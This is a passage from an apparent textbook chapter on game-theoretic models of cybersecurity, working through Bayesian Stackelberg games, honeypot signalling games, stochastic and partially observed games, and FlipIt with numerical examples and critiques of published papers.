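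The number of combinations is still exponential in the worst case. With four responses and 14 types, there are more than 268 million combinations, although DOBSS needs only 56 yes-or-no variables to describe them. The software saves time by ruling out whole groups of combinations that can't contain the best solution.

Paruchuri and colleagues tested DOBSS on games in which a robot patrols houses and a robber watches its routes before choosing which house to rob. With three houses, the older method could solve games with at most seven types of robber within 30 minutes, while DOBSS solved games with 14 types in under ten seconds. With four houses and 14 types, DOBSS took up to 400 seconds on a desktop computer of the time. Its running time still grew exponentially with the number of types.

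They also computed the Nash equilibrium that was best for the defender. With four houses, the defender's strategy from that equilibrium gave it almost 8% less on average than the best commitment.

### Attackers who imitate another type

A defender who meets the same opponent repeatedly may learn the opponent's type and choose a strategy to match, but this gives the opponent a reason to imitate a different type. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a wildlife park where rangers can patrol one of two areas. The poacher's type depends on black-market prices and is equally likely to be A or B. Each cell lists the payoffs of the defender, type A and type B, in that order.

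| | Poacher goes to area 1 | Poacher goes to area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Rangers patrol area 1** | 1, −1, −1 | −1, 1/3, 1 |
| **Rangers patrol area 2** | −1, 3, 1 | 0.99, −1, −1 |

If the rangers know they face type A, they should patrol area 1 three quarters of the time. This gives the poacher 0 and the rangers 1/2, provided the poacher breaks the tie in the rangers' favour. Against type B, the rangers should divide their time equally, which gives both sides 0. A type A poacher who consistently acts like type B therefore gets the rangers to patrol area 1 only half the time, and gains 1 on average by going there. The rangers' payoff falls from 1/2 to 0.

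The defender can remove the temptation by changing how the tie is broken. Against type B, the rangers still divide their time almost equally, but patrol area 1 very slightly more, so that type B prefers area 2. A type A poacher imitating type B must now go to area 2 as well, where their expected payoff is −1/3, so they do better by acting naturally. The defender's average payoff is about 0.25. A single patrol strategy for both types can't be manipulated in this way, but gives the defender 0 at best.

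This works only if the poacher has to keep pretending after the rangers have chosen their strategy. A type A poacher who could stop pretending at that point would go to area 1 and gain 1. In some applications it is hard to stop, as when a customer picks a contract meant for someone else, but a poacher who has already fooled the rangers has less reason to continue.

Gan and colleagues prove that, with many opponent types, even approximating the defender's best policy is NP-hard. With n types and payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee at least 1/n of the best payoff, and no polynomial-time algorithm can do much better in general unless P = NP. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of types is fixed.

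Imitation can also benefit both sides. In a Prisoners' Dilemma where one player commits first, the follower may pretend to prefer cooperation. The leader then commits to cooperating and the follower cooperates to keep up the pretence, so both do better than if both defected.

### Honeypots and signalling games

Defenders use deception too. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) reviewed 24 articles and sorted the methods into six kinds, including moving target defence, "honey-x" (honeypots and similar lures) and longer engagement with attackers who have been lured in. Researchers often model honeypots with signalling games, in which a sender who knows their own type chooses a signal, and a receiver acts after seeing it. Unlike a Stackelberg leader, the sender doesn't commit to a strategy before learning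 their type.

In a separating equilibrium, different types send different signals, so the receiver learns the sender's type. In a pooling equilibrium, every type sends the same signal, so the receiver learns nothing about the sender's type. In a partly separating equilibrium, at least one type randomizes between signals, so the signal changes the receiver's belief without fully revealing the type.

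In 2011, Thomas Carroll and Daniel Grosu analysed a game in which real machines could be disguised as honeypots and honeypots as real machines. A simpler version shows all three kinds of equilibrium. A machine is a honeypot with probability h. Real machines always look ordinary, while a honeypot looks suspicious unless the defender spends 1 to disguise it. The attacker sees how the machine looks and either attacks or leaves. As in the alarm game, a successful attack on a real machine gives the attacker 5 and the defender −5, and the attacker loses 1 by attacking a honeypot. The defender gains 2 from an attack on a honeypot, because it reveals the attacker's methods.

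The attacker leaves suspicious machines alone, since they must be honeypots. An ordinary-looking machine is worth attacking unless the probability that it is a honeypot exceeds 5/6.

If h is below 5/6, the defender disguises every honeypot and the attacker attacks everything, which is a pooling equilibrium. Disguising a honeypot gains the defender 2 − 1 = 1, but the real machines are no safer.

If h is above 5/6, disguising every honeypot would make the attacker leave, and the money spent on disguises would be wasted. The defender instead disguises just enough honeypots to make the attacker indifferent between attacking an ordinary-looking machine and leaving. The attacker attacks ordinary-looking machines half the time, which makes a disguise worth exactly what it costs. With nine honeypots for every real machine, the defender disguises 5/9 of the honeypots. This equilibrium is partly separating,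 because every suspicious-looking machine is a honeypot but the ordinary-looking ones include both honeypots and real machines.

If a disguise subtracts more than 2 from the defender's payoff, the defender never uses one. The attacker can then tell the two kinds of machine apart, and the equilibrium is separating.

With these payoffs, honeypots protect real machines only if there are more than five honeypots for every real machine. A few honeypots may still be worthwhile for what they reveal about attackers. Honeypots would also deter more if attacking one did the attacker more harm, for example by exposing valuable malware. If the attacker lost 5 instead of 1, one honeypot for every real machine would make attacking unprofitable on average.

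The attacker may also be able to test machines before attacking. Suppose the defender disguises all nine honeypots, and a test detects half of them but never flags a real machine as a honeypot. About 82% of the machines that pass are honeypots, so attacking is worthwhile again.

### Do human attackers fall for it?

In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (2021), Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues tested decoys in a penetration test with more than 130 professional red teamers, who attack their clients' networks to find weaknesses. Some participants faced a network with decoys and others didn't. The researchers told some of each group that deception might be present. The combination of decoys and a warning hindered attackers the most.

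This suggests that a defender doesn't have to keep the use of honeypots secret, which fits the signalling game, where the attacker knows how common honeypots are. However, the experiment compared decoys with no decoys and didn't test any particular equilibrium.

*Toward Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models* (Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) describes a game that comes closer to such a test. Players acted as insiders who chose a computer to attack, then sometimes saw a possibly false warning that someone was monitoring it. The defender's algorithm set the rate of false warnings so that attacking after a warning was worth nothing on average, and a perfectly rational attacker was supposed to withdraw. Players attacked far more often than this predicted.

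The prediction relied on attackers breaking ties in the defender's favour, as in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. A more cautious defender would send fewer false warnings to make each warning more believable.

### Where the prior comes from

All these solutions depend on the probabilities of the types. Gan and colleagues suggest that rangers could estimate these probabilities from past black-market prices. Huang and Zhu use past experience where there is any, and otherwise treat every type as equally likely, an assumption they call unbiased.

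Assigning equal probabilities to the types is still an assumption about how common attackers are. With two types, attacker and harmless visitor, it implies that half of all visitors are attackers. If the modeller divides attackers into thieves and spies, the figure becomes two thirds, although the visitors haven't changed. In the alarm game, the defender raises the alarm five times in six with either figure. If only one visitor in a hundred is an attacker, the defender's expected payoff from this strategy is about −0.83, compared with −0.05 for never raising the alarm.

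Underestimating the threat can also lower the defender's payoff. A defender who thinks 10% of visitors are attackers never raises the alarm. If the true figure is 30%, the defender's payoff is −1.5, compared with −0.83 for the best commitment.

The players must also share the same prior. In the alarm game without commitment, attackers must know the defender's estimate of m to attack with probability 1/(5m), and it is unclear how they would learn it. Commitment helps because attackers then need only observe the alarm rate, and the defender need only estimate whether m is above or below 1/6.

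Evidence can correct a poor prior if the types behave differently. Suppose the defender starts out believing there is a 1% chance that a visitor is an attacker, and the detector described above flags the visitor on three separate visits. If the flags are independent, the probability rises to about 98%.

### Attackers who aren't on the list

If the defender assigns a type zero prior probability, no evidence can raise it. Suppose the defender considers only thieves and commits to an alarm rate of 5/6, expecting a payoff of −0.83. A spy who values a breach at 20 expects to gain 2.5 by attacking, so the spy always attacks and the defender's expected payoff is −1.67.

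In the model, every listed attacker would have waited, so these attacks have probability zero and Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. When this happens in Huang and Zhu's model, the defender goes back to the original prior. This lets the calculation continue, but it discards earlier evidence and ignores a sign that the model is wrong.

Less obvious errors can be worse, because Bayes' rule still gives an answer, but the wrong one. Suppose the defender uses the same detector and starts with a 10% chance that a visitor is an attacker. The visitor is a careful attacker whom the detector flags on only one visit in five. That is four times the 5% rate for harmless visitors, but much closer to it than to the 90% the defender expects from attackers. After ten visits with two flags, the defender puts the chance that the visitor is an attacker at less than one in a million.

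If the list had included a careful attacker with a flag rate of 20%, the same ten visits would have roughly quadrupled the odds that the visitor was that type rather than harmless. Collins and colleagues recommend basing types on what defenders can measure, such as which of a system's known vulnerabilities an attacker can exploit. This would give a longer and better-founded list, though it would still omit attackers who use a vulnerability nobody else has discovered. Longer lists also make the best commitment harder to compute, since ten vulnerabilities already allow 1,024 different sets.

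## Stochastic games, where attacks unfold through states

In a stochastic game, each side's action earns an immediate payoff and affects which state comes next. Lloyd Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) introduced this class of games.

### States, transitions and discounting

A two-player stochastic game consists of:

- a finite set of states
- a set of actions for each player, which may differ between states
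- a payoff g(s, i, j) for each player when the state is s and the players choose actions i and j
- a transition probability q(s′ | s, i, j), which is the chance that the next state is s′
- a discount factor δ, at least 0 and below 1, which sets how much the players care about the future.

In each round, both players see the state and choose their actions at the same time. They receive their payoffs, and the next state is then drawn at random. A payoff t rounds from now is multiplied by δᵗ, where δ is the discount factor. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, mention that 1 − δ can also be read as the probability that the game stops after each round. With δ = 0.9, the game would then last ten rounds on average.

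A Markov strategy sets the probability of each action in each state, regardless of how the game got there. It is stationary if those probabilities stay the same over time. Shapley proved that each side in a discounted zero-sum game has an optimal stationary strategy. Ignoring the past is safe only if the state includes everything from the past that still matters, which can make the number of states very large. *Stochastic Games for Security in Networks with Interdependent Nodes* (2010) describes a common design in which the state records whether each node of a network is compromised, so a network of twenty nodes has more than a million states.

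### Shapley's equation

Suppose the game is zero-sum and g is the defender's payoff. If the players knew what every state was worth from the next round on, the current round would be an ordinary normal form game. Its payoffs would be today's payoff plus the discounted worth of wherever the players end up. Shapley's equation requires these worths to be consistent with one another:

v(s) = val [ g(s, i, j) + δ Σ q(s′ | s, i, j) v(s′) ].

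The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and val is the minimax value of the matrix in brackets, which has a row for each defender action i and a column for each attacker action j.

The unknown v appears on both sides of the equation, which can be solved by value iteration. The modeller starts with any guess, such as 0 for every state, puts it into the right-hand side, solves one small zero-sum game per state and uses the results as the next guess, then repeats. *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) explains why this works. If no entry of a matrix changes by more than some amount, its minimax value can't change by more than that amount either. Since the guess enters the matrix multiplied by δ, each pass shrinks the largest error to at most δ times its previous size. The guesses therefore approach a single solution from any starting guess.

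The calculation takes more passes when players give more weight to future payoffs, which corresponds to a higher δ. If every payoff is between −5 and 5 and the first guess is 0, guaranteeing an error below 0.01 takes 10 passes when δ is 0.5 and 81 when δ is 0.9.

### A system that can be compromised

A simple example is a system with two states, healthy and compromised. In the healthy state, the defender chooses whether to scan, which costs 1, and the attacker chooses whether to attack. A scan that catches an attack returns 2, for a net gain of 1. An attack without a scan compromises the system. The compromised state lasts one round, in which neither side has a choice and the defender loses 5. The defender then repairs the system. The table gives the defender's immediate payoff and the next state for each pair of choices in the healthy state.

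| | Attack | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Scan** | 1, healthy | −1, healthy |
| **No scan** | 0, compromised | 0, healthy |

Treat the game as zero-sum, and let v be the value of the healthy state and c the value of the compromised one. Since repair always follows, c = −5 + δv. Let L = δ(v − c), which is how much the defender's future suffers from a compromise. If the defender scans with probability x, the defender's expected payoff is

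- −x + δv if the attacker waits
- x − (1 − x)L + δv if the attacker attacks.

The defender's best mix makes these equal, so 2x = (1 − x)L and x = L/(2 + L).

To find L, note that the first expression must equal v, so (1 − δ)v = −x. It follows that v − c = 5 − x. A compromised round costs the defender 5 instead of the x that a healthy round costs on average. Putting L = δ(5 − x) into the formula for x gives

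δx² − (2 + 6δ)x + 5δ = 0.

When δ is 0.5, this becomes x² − 10x + 5 = 0, and the root between 0 and 1 is 5 − √20, or about 0.53. The attacker has to make the defender indifferent about scanning, and a similar calculation gives an attack probability of 1/(2 + L).

| Discount factor | Scan probability | Attack probability | Chance of compromise in a healthy round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | anything up to 0.5 | up to 50% |
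| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 6% |

Value iteration reaches the same answer without any algebra. These are its first passes with δ = 0.5, starting from 0 for both states:

| Pass | Healthy | Compromised | Scan probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.56 | −5 | 0.56 |
| 3 | −0.80 | −5.28 | 0.53 |
| 4 | −0.93 | −5.40 | 0.53 |
| Limit | −1.06 | −5.53 | 0.53 |

The scan probability settles well before the values do, which is convenient for a defender who only needs the strategy.

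The defender scans more often when the players are more patient, because the harm from a compromise arrives a round late. At a discount factor of δ = 0, neither player counts that harm, so scanning only lowers the defender's payoff. As δ rises, an unopposed attack becomes worth more to the attacker, and the defender has to scan more often to make attacking no better than waiting. But the scan probability rises only to about 0.68 as δ approaches 1, because a compromise never lasts more than one round. If each repair worked only half the time, the scan probability at δ = 0.9 would be about 0.78.

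### What is lost outside zero-sum games

In the zero-sum version, every wasted scan is a gain for the attacker, though few real attackers would see it that way. Suppose instead that the attacker gains 5 from a compromised round, loses 2 when caught and gains nothing from wasted scans. Waiting then earns the attacker nothing, so the defender has to choose x such that 2x = 5δ(1 − x). At δ = 0.9, the scan probability is 0.69 instead of 0.66. The attack probability stays at 0.17 because the defender's payoffs haven't changed.

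The two sides can now also differ in patience. As in the alarm game, each side's probabilities depend only on the other side, so the defender would scan 56% of the time against an attacker with a discount factor of 0.5, however patient the defender is.

Larger general-sum games are rarely this easy to solve. Value iteration relies on each round's matrix having one value to carry back to the round before. A general-sum matrix can have several equilibria with different payoffs, as with the two firms deciding whether to buy protection, and value iteration's errors are no longer guaranteed to shrink. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof that no method of the value-iteration type can find equilibria in Markov strategies for every general-sum game.

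In a Markov perfect equilibrium, each player uses a Markov strategy, and no player could gain by switching to another one, whatever state the game starts in. Such equilibria exist, and Deng and colleagues prove that finding an approximate one is PPAD-complete. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player normal form game is also PPAD-complete, so adding states doesn't put the problem in a harder complexity class.

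Zero-sum games pose a separate difficulty when the players are extremely patient. In 2019, when Attia and Oliu-Barton wrote, it was a famous open problem whether any method could find the value in polynomial time. Their formula gives a separate equation for each starting state, but it uses a matrix with a row for every way of assigning one action to each state. With 20 states and two actions in each, the matrix has more than a million rows.

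### Lye and Wing's network

*Game Strategies in Network Security* (Lye and Wing, 2002) is an early application of stochastic games to computer security. The network has a public web server, a file server and a workstation behind a firewall. Each state lists the software running on each machine, whether the attacker has compromised an account there, whether its data are intact and how busy each of four network links is. This allows about four billion states, of which Lye and Wing use 18.

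The attacker has ten actions besides doing nothing, including attacking the web server's software, installing a program that captures passwords and shutting down the network. The administrator has seven, most of them repairs such as removing a compromised account or restoring the website. In three scenarios, each a sequence of states, the attacker defaces the website, floods the network from inside or steals data from the workstation.

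In the theft, each successful step leads to the next state. The first attack on the server always gives the attacker a foothold. Gaining access then succeeds with probability 0.5, installing the password-capturing program with probability 0.5 and breaking into the workstation with probability 0.9. If the administrator did nothing and the attacker had one try at each step, the attacker would reach the workstation 22.5% of the time.

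Lye and Wing measure most payoffs in minutes of the administrator's recovery time, as estimated by the manager of a university department's network. For example, removing a compromised account and restarting the web server takes 10 minutes. The exception is stealing the data, which they give a reward of 999 to reflect its severity, compared with 50 for breaking into the workstation. The game is general-sum because the attacker's gains don't always equal the administrator's losses. Lye and Wing compute equilibria with a non-linear program that finds both sides' strategies and values together. A game like theirs always has at least one equilibrium in Markov strategies but may have several.

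The transition probabilities come from intuition, and the paper suggests that case studies, statistics or simulations could supply better ones. I trust the model's structure much more than its output. The 999 alone contributes about 225 to the attacker's expected reward from the theft, and a modeller could as easily have chosen 300 or 5,000.

### Moving targets and the cost of switching

Collins and colleagues note that in moving target defence, the defender has to balance the protection from changing a system's configuration against the cost of the change. The usual Stackelberg models describe a defence by how often each configuration appears, which is not enough to calculate that cost.

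A defender can run configuration A or B, and the attacker prepares an exploit for one of them. The defender loses 4 if the exploit matches the running configuration, and loses 1 for each switch. If the defender switches with the same probability every round, each configuration runs half the time in the long run, whether the defender switches often or rarely.

| Chance of switching each round | Loss if the attacker knows only the 50–50 split | Loss if the attacker also learns last round's configuration |
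|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

In the first column of losses, the exploit matches half the time, so the defender should switch as rarely as possible. In the second column, the attacker prepares for last round's configuration against a slow defender and is right nine times in ten, but prepares for the other configuration against a defender who always switches and is always right. The defender therefore does best by switching half the time.

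A game without states treats all three defenders as identical. To tell them apart, the modeller has to make the current configuration the state and let the defender choose the next configuration from there. States matter even more when there are many configurations, because moving a website to a new address is easier than moving it to a new operating system. In 2020 Henger Li, Wen Shen and Zizhan Zheng published a Markov Stackelberg game of this kind, in which the switching cost depends on both the old and the new configuration and the defender also chooses how long to wait before moving.

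### Attrition, where targets disappear

Guarding a target may not make it less attractive to the attacker in a game with states, though that rule seems obvious in static security games. *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker-Defender Attrition Game* (Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott, 2025) studies a defender whose unguarded assets disappear when attacked. The state is the set of surviving assets. Each period, the defender makes a new commitment, which the attacker observes before striking.

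In one example, a defender has one guard to protect three assets over two periods. The attacker gains only 1 by destroying asset 1 and loses nothing by striking it while it is guarded. Assets 2 and 3 are worth 4 each, but the attacker loses 7 by striking either while it is guarded. A defender who ignores the second period guards asset 1 most often, with a probability of about 0.38, and each of the others with a probability of 0.31.

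A defender who gives the second period full weight leaves asset 1 unguarded. If the attacker destroys it, the attacker gains 1 now but must strike one of the two dangerous assets next period, for an expected loss of 1.5 and a total of −0.5. If a guard saves asset 1, the attacker gains nothing now but faces all three assets next period, which is worth about 0.62. Guarding asset 1 therefore makes it a more attractive target. The defender covers each of the other assets with probability 0.45 and leaves about a tenth of the guard's time unused. The defender switches to this policy abruptly when the discount factor reaches 26/55, or about 0.47.

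The result depends on the attacker having to strike every period. When Iqbal and colleagues let the attacker decline, the effect disappeared from the example, and a search of several thousand similar games found no cases of it. They consider forced strikes natural in combat, but a computer intruder can nearly always wait, so network defenders have little reason to copy this policy.

### When the defender can't see the state

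All the games so far in this section assume that both sides see the state. This is often reasonable for the attacker, since an intruder usually knows which machines they control. It is a poor assumption for the defender, especially against advanced persistent threats. When the administrator can't see a compromise, Lye and Wing give them no actions in that state. This stops the administrator from responding to a compromise they haven't detected, but also from acting on a suspicion.

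The two-state example has the same weakness, because repair after one round assumes that the defender notices the compromise at once. If only a scan could reveal it and the defender kept scanning 66% of the time, a compromise would last about 1.5 rounds on average and cause a loss of 7.6 instead of 5. The attacker would then gain more from attacking than the solution assumes.

In a partially observed stochastic game, each player receives a signal after each round instead of seeing the state. The signal's probabilities depend on the state and the actions. Suppose the defender skips a scan in the two-state example with δ = 0.9. The attacker attacks with probability 0.17, so this is also the probability that the system is now compromised. If a compromised system sets off an alert 60% of the time and a healthy one 10% of the time, an alert raises the defender's estimate of that probability to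 about 55%, and no alert lowers it to about 8%.

The defender's belief is an estimate that assigns a probability to each state, and it is used in place of the state. If both sides have private signals, however, the defender's best action depends on what the attacker believes, which depends on what the attacker thinks the defender believes, and so on.

Karel Horák, Branislav Bošanský and colleagues avoid this regress by making the game one-sided. The attacker sees the state and everything the defender sees and does, so the attacker can work out the defender's belief. In an early example, *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2016), the pursuer can't see the evader, but the evader knows where the pursuer is. Assuming the attacker sees this much is pessimistic for the defender, which makes the solution safer to use when nobody knows how much the attacker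 can see.

The value of a one-sided zero-sum game depends only on the belief b and satisfies a version of Shapley's equation:

V(b) = max over p of min over q of E[ g + δV(b′) ].

Here p is the defender's mix, q gives the attacker's mix in each possible state, and b′ is the belief the defender computes by Bayes' rule from b, q and the new observation.

There are infinitely many beliefs, so nobody can solve the equation one belief at a time, but the convexity of the function V helps. An attacker who knows the state responds separately in each one, so any given defender plan has a definite worst-case payoff for each starting state. The plan's payoff at belief b is the average of these numbers, weighted by b, which plots as a straight line when there are two states. V is the highest of all such lines at each point, so it is convex. Heuristic search value iteration uses this convexity to maintain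 an upper and a lower bound on V. It simulates play to find beliefs where the bounds are still far apart and tightens them there.

Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues (2022) extended the method to zero-sum games in which both sides have private information, in *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*. They proved that it can get arbitrarily close to the optimal solution in finite time, though that time can still be far too long for a network of realistic size.

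### When to act on a suspicion

Kim Hammar and Rolf Stadler reduced the problem to deciding when the defender should act. In their model, an optimal stopping game, the defender watches a stream of alerts and chooses when to take a defensive action that also disrupts legitimate users. The attacker chooses when to start and stop the intrusion.

The defender's best response is to act once the probability of an intrusion passes a threshold. A two-step example with invented numbers shows why. The defender loses 2 by cutting off a server and 10 by leaving an intruder in place for good. If the defender has to decide now, cutting off the server is better when the probability of an intruder, b, is above 0.2.

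Now let the defender wait one round for a test that detects 90% of intruders and wrongly flags 10% of harmless visitors. An intruder does 3 of extra damage in the meantime. If the defender then follows the test, the expected cost of waiting is

3b + b(0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10) + (1 − b)(0.1 × 2) = 0.2 + 5.6b.

This exceeds 2 when b is above about 0.32. The loss from acting does not depend on b, while the loss from waiting rises with b, so they can cross only once. The prospect of better evidence raises the threshold from 20% to 32%.

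Thresholds also make the strategy much easier to learn, because the defender needs only one number for each action still available rather than a response to every possible belief. In *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, Hammar (2024) describes a program that finds these numbers by simulating many intrusions with slightly different thresholds and moving towards the ones that work better. Since the attacker adapts too, the two sides take turns learning a best response to the average of what the other has done so far, a procedure called fictitious play.

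To get realistic alert probabilities for the simulation, Hammar runs attacks and ordinary traffic on a digital twin, a working copy of the main parts of a company's network, then records the alerts and fits the game to them. This is a real advance on Lye and Wing's intuitive probabilities. The strategy learned in simulation is then tested on the twin, partly by measuring how much of the attacker's traffic and how much of the clients' traffic it blocks. Earlier systems with a guarantee of optimality had been evaluated only through mathematical analysis or simulation.

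The thesis claims to demonstrate optimal security response on an IT infrastructure, but "optimal" is relative to the fitted game. The attackers on the twin choose from a list of actions that the researchers wrote, and an intruder with a quieter method would produce different alerts from those the thresholds are based on. Size is also a problem because the numbers of states, observations and actions grow with the number of machines. One of the thesis's six papers therefore splits the game into smaller parts and learns a response for each.

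### Hidden attackers on attack graphs

Hammar's defender gradually learns from alerts, but the defender in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) learns nothing between decisions, perhaps because the sensors report too late. The game takes place on an attack graph, which maps the steps an intruder can take from one weakness to another towards a critical asset. The attacker is already somewhere inside, and the defender treats every position short of the target as equally likely when choosing where to put a limited number of detectors.

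The defender returns at random times, and the attacker moves in between. If the attacker takes an average of λ steps per hour and the defender returns an average of μ times per hour, the attacker's chance of completing at least n steps before the defender's next visit is (λ/(λ + μ))ⁿ. With λ = 3 and μ = 1, a two-step route succeeds 56% of the time and a four-step route 32%.

Kouam and Rass compare three attackers: one who sees where the detectors are, one who knows nothing, and one with uncertain beliefs that the defender can try to manipulate. In their small example, the defender has one detector. An attack through either of two short routes, B or C, succeeds 80% of the time if the route is unguarded, and an attack through a long route succeeds 35% of the time. An attacker who sees the detector takes an unguarded short route and succeeds 80% of the time. They put the success rate of an attacker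 with uncertain beliefs at 60%, and conclude that limiting what attackers can find out helps the defender.

The conclusion is plausible, but the example exaggerates the need for deception. The attacker chooses the route they believe is more likely to have the detector, which is backwards, though swapping B and C fixes this. More importantly, the example doesn't let the defender randomise, because Kouam and Rass consider random placement hard to carry out in a company. If the defender tossed a coin to place the detector at B or C and hid the result, the attacker would succeed 40% of the time on either short route and 35% on the long one. Even an attacker who knew about the coin could do no better than 40%, well below their 60% success rate when the defender manipulates beliefs.

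## FlipIt, a game of taking control unseen

In FlipIt, an attacker and a defender compete for control of one resource, such as a password, a cryptographic key or a whole network. Neither can see the other, whereas in Kouam and Rass's game only the defender can't see the opponent. Either player can take control at any moment by making a move, which has a fixed cost. Players find out who was in control only when they move, so they sometimes incur that cost when they already hold the resource.

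To model advanced persistent threats, van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, introduced the game after attackers breached the security company RSA, where three of the four authors worked. The defender's move might be reinstalling a server's software, and the attacker's might be tricking an employee into opening an infected file. Each player's payoff is

share of time in control − cost per move × moves per unit of time,

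averaged over an endless game. The two shares add up to 1, but both sides also pay for their moves, so the game isn't zero-sum.

### Moving at regular intervals

Suppose each player moves at fixed intervals from a random starting time and learns nothing useful during the game. The defender moves α₀ times a day at a cost of k₀ per move, and the attacker moves α₁ times a day at a cost of k₁ per move. Costs are measured in days of control.

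If the defender moves at least as often as the attacker, the attacker moves in a fraction α₁/α₀ of the intervals between the defender's moves. An attack is equally likely to come at any point in the interval, so on average the attacker holds the resource for half of it. The payoffs are

- defender: 1 − α₁/(2α₀) − k₀α₀
- attacker: α₁/(2α₀) − k₁α₁ = α₁(1/(2α₀) − k₁).

The bracket is zero when α₀ = 1/(2k₁), and the attacker then gets the same payoff from any rate up to the defender's. The defender's payoff is highest when α₁/(2α₀²) = k₀, which gives α₁ = k₀/(2k₁²). These rates are the equilibrium if k₀ is below k₁.

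With a cost per move of 1 for the defender and 2 for the attacker, the defender moves every four days and the attacker every eight. The attacker holds the resource a quarter of the time, which exactly covers the cost of attacking, so the attacker nets 0. The defender nets 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If the costs are equal, both net 0. If the defender's cost is higher, the defender nets 0 and the attacker has a positive net gain.

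As in the alarm game, the defender acts less often when attacking becomes more costly. If k₁ doubles to 4, the defender moves every eight days instead of every four. But the attacker then moves only every 32 days and holds the resource an eighth of the time, so the defender is safer than before, unlike in the alarm game.

### Making the attacker give up

A defender who can commit to a rate does better. If the defender moves slightly more often than every four days, an attacker who gets in will hold the resource for slightly less than two days on average. An attack costs as much as two days of control is worth, so the attacker is better off quitting. The defender then has permanent control and a net payoff of almost 0.75.

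The defender moves at almost the same rate as in the Nash equilibrium, and the whole gain comes from the attacker's absence. Without commitment, the defender would slow down once the attacker had gone, and the attacker would return. If the defender moves exactly every four days, the attacker is indifferent between staying out and attacking, and might attack every four days, leaving the defender with 0.25. Moving every 3.9 days removes this indifference and gives the defender about 0.74.

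Van Dijk and colleagues show that a defender who commits to a regular schedule does best by driving the attacker out whenever the attacker's move cost, k₁, is at least about 54% of the defender's, k₀. Driving the attacker out can therefore be worthwhile even when the defender's move cost is higher, though at the 54% limit the defender's net benefit is only about 0.07.

### Attackers who learn the schedule

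Moving at regular intervals is the best choice against an opponent who learns nothing during the game. Irregular moves at the same average rate leave some long gaps, and an attack is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. But an attacker who learns when the defender last moved can predict the next move and take over immediately after it.

An exponential schedule prevents this. The chance that the defender moves in the next hour is always the same, so knowing the time of the last move doesn't help. In a delayed exponential schedule, the defender waits a fixed time after each move and then follows an exponential schedule until the next one. The table compares these schedules for costs of 1 and 2.

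| Defender's schedule | What the attacker learns | Attacker's reply | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 4 days | Nothing | Every 8 days | 0.50 |
| Just under 4 days apart | The defender's rate | Quits | 0.75 |
| Every 4 days | Time of the last move | Moves straight after the defender | −0.25 |
| Just under 2 days apart | Time of the last move | Quits | 0.50 |
| Exponential, 2 days on average | Time of the last move | Quits | 0.50 |
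| Delayed exponential, 3.6 days on average | Time of the last move | Quits | 0.72 |

The last row comes from simulations with costs of 5 and 10, rescaled here. At these costs, the plain exponential schedule is no better than fast regular moves, but it helps more when the two sides' costs are close. With equal costs, regular moves give the defender at most 0, a plain exponential schedule gives about 0.13, and a delayed exponential schedule gives about 0.16.

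The advantage of the delayed schedule depends on the rule that the attacker must move to learn when the defender last moved. An attacker who could see the defender's moves as they happened would move immediately after each one, paying 2 each time and holding the resource for 3.6 days on average.

### A program that learns when to move

The attackers in the table already know the best reply. In *QFlip*, Oakley and Oprea (2019) wrote a program that learns one by playing. At each time step, the program chooses whether to move. It updates its estimate of how good each choice is, based on the time since its own last move, the time since the opponent's last known move, or both. They proved that one version eventually learns to move immediately after each move by an opponent who moves at regular intervals.

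In simulations, the program also came close to the best reply to an exponential opponent. Against regular moves, its average payoff was usually 5% to 50% higher than that of an earlier "greedy" method, which must know the opponent's schedule in advance and sometimes quits when it should continue. Oakley and Oprea say their program needs no prior knowledge of the opponent's strategy, but in the simulations they gave it the opponent's true average interval between moves.

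The program also learns slowly. Against an opponent who moved every 50 steps, it needed about 8,000 steps with its best settings, or 160 of the opponent's moves. That would take 39 years if the opponent were resetting a password every 90 days, but less than a week if the opponent were rebuilding a virtual machine every hour. The threat from such a learner therefore depends on how often the defender moves.

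### Resetting passwords and changing keys

The best-known application is a worked example by Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*. They assume that control of a company email account is worth $2 a day to either side and that a reset costs $17, based on the cost of a help desk call. Stolen email passwords sold for $4 to $30 in 2008. A thief who knows the timing of 90-day resets can steal each new password immediately, so the resets cost money and achieve nothing. The table gives the best exponential schedules as an alternative to these fixed resets.

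| Price of a stolen password | Average time between resets | Thief's reply | Defender's payoff per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 289 days | Every 35 days | $0.06 |
| $18 | 66 days | Every 42 days | $0.27 |
| $20 | 10 days | Quits | $0.30 |
| $30 | 15 days | Quits | $0.87 |

I wouldn't set a password policy from this table. When the price rises from $18 to $20, the recommended interval falls from 66 days to 10, although the defender gains only three cents a day. People who have to invent a new password every ten days may also choose weaker ones, which would be cheaper to steal.

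The case for random resets also depends on the thief not noticing a reset straight away. A thief can notice one by trying to log in, though failed logins may attract attention. If the thief notices at once and can immediately steal the new password, an exponential schedule protects the account no better than a fixed one with the same average interval.

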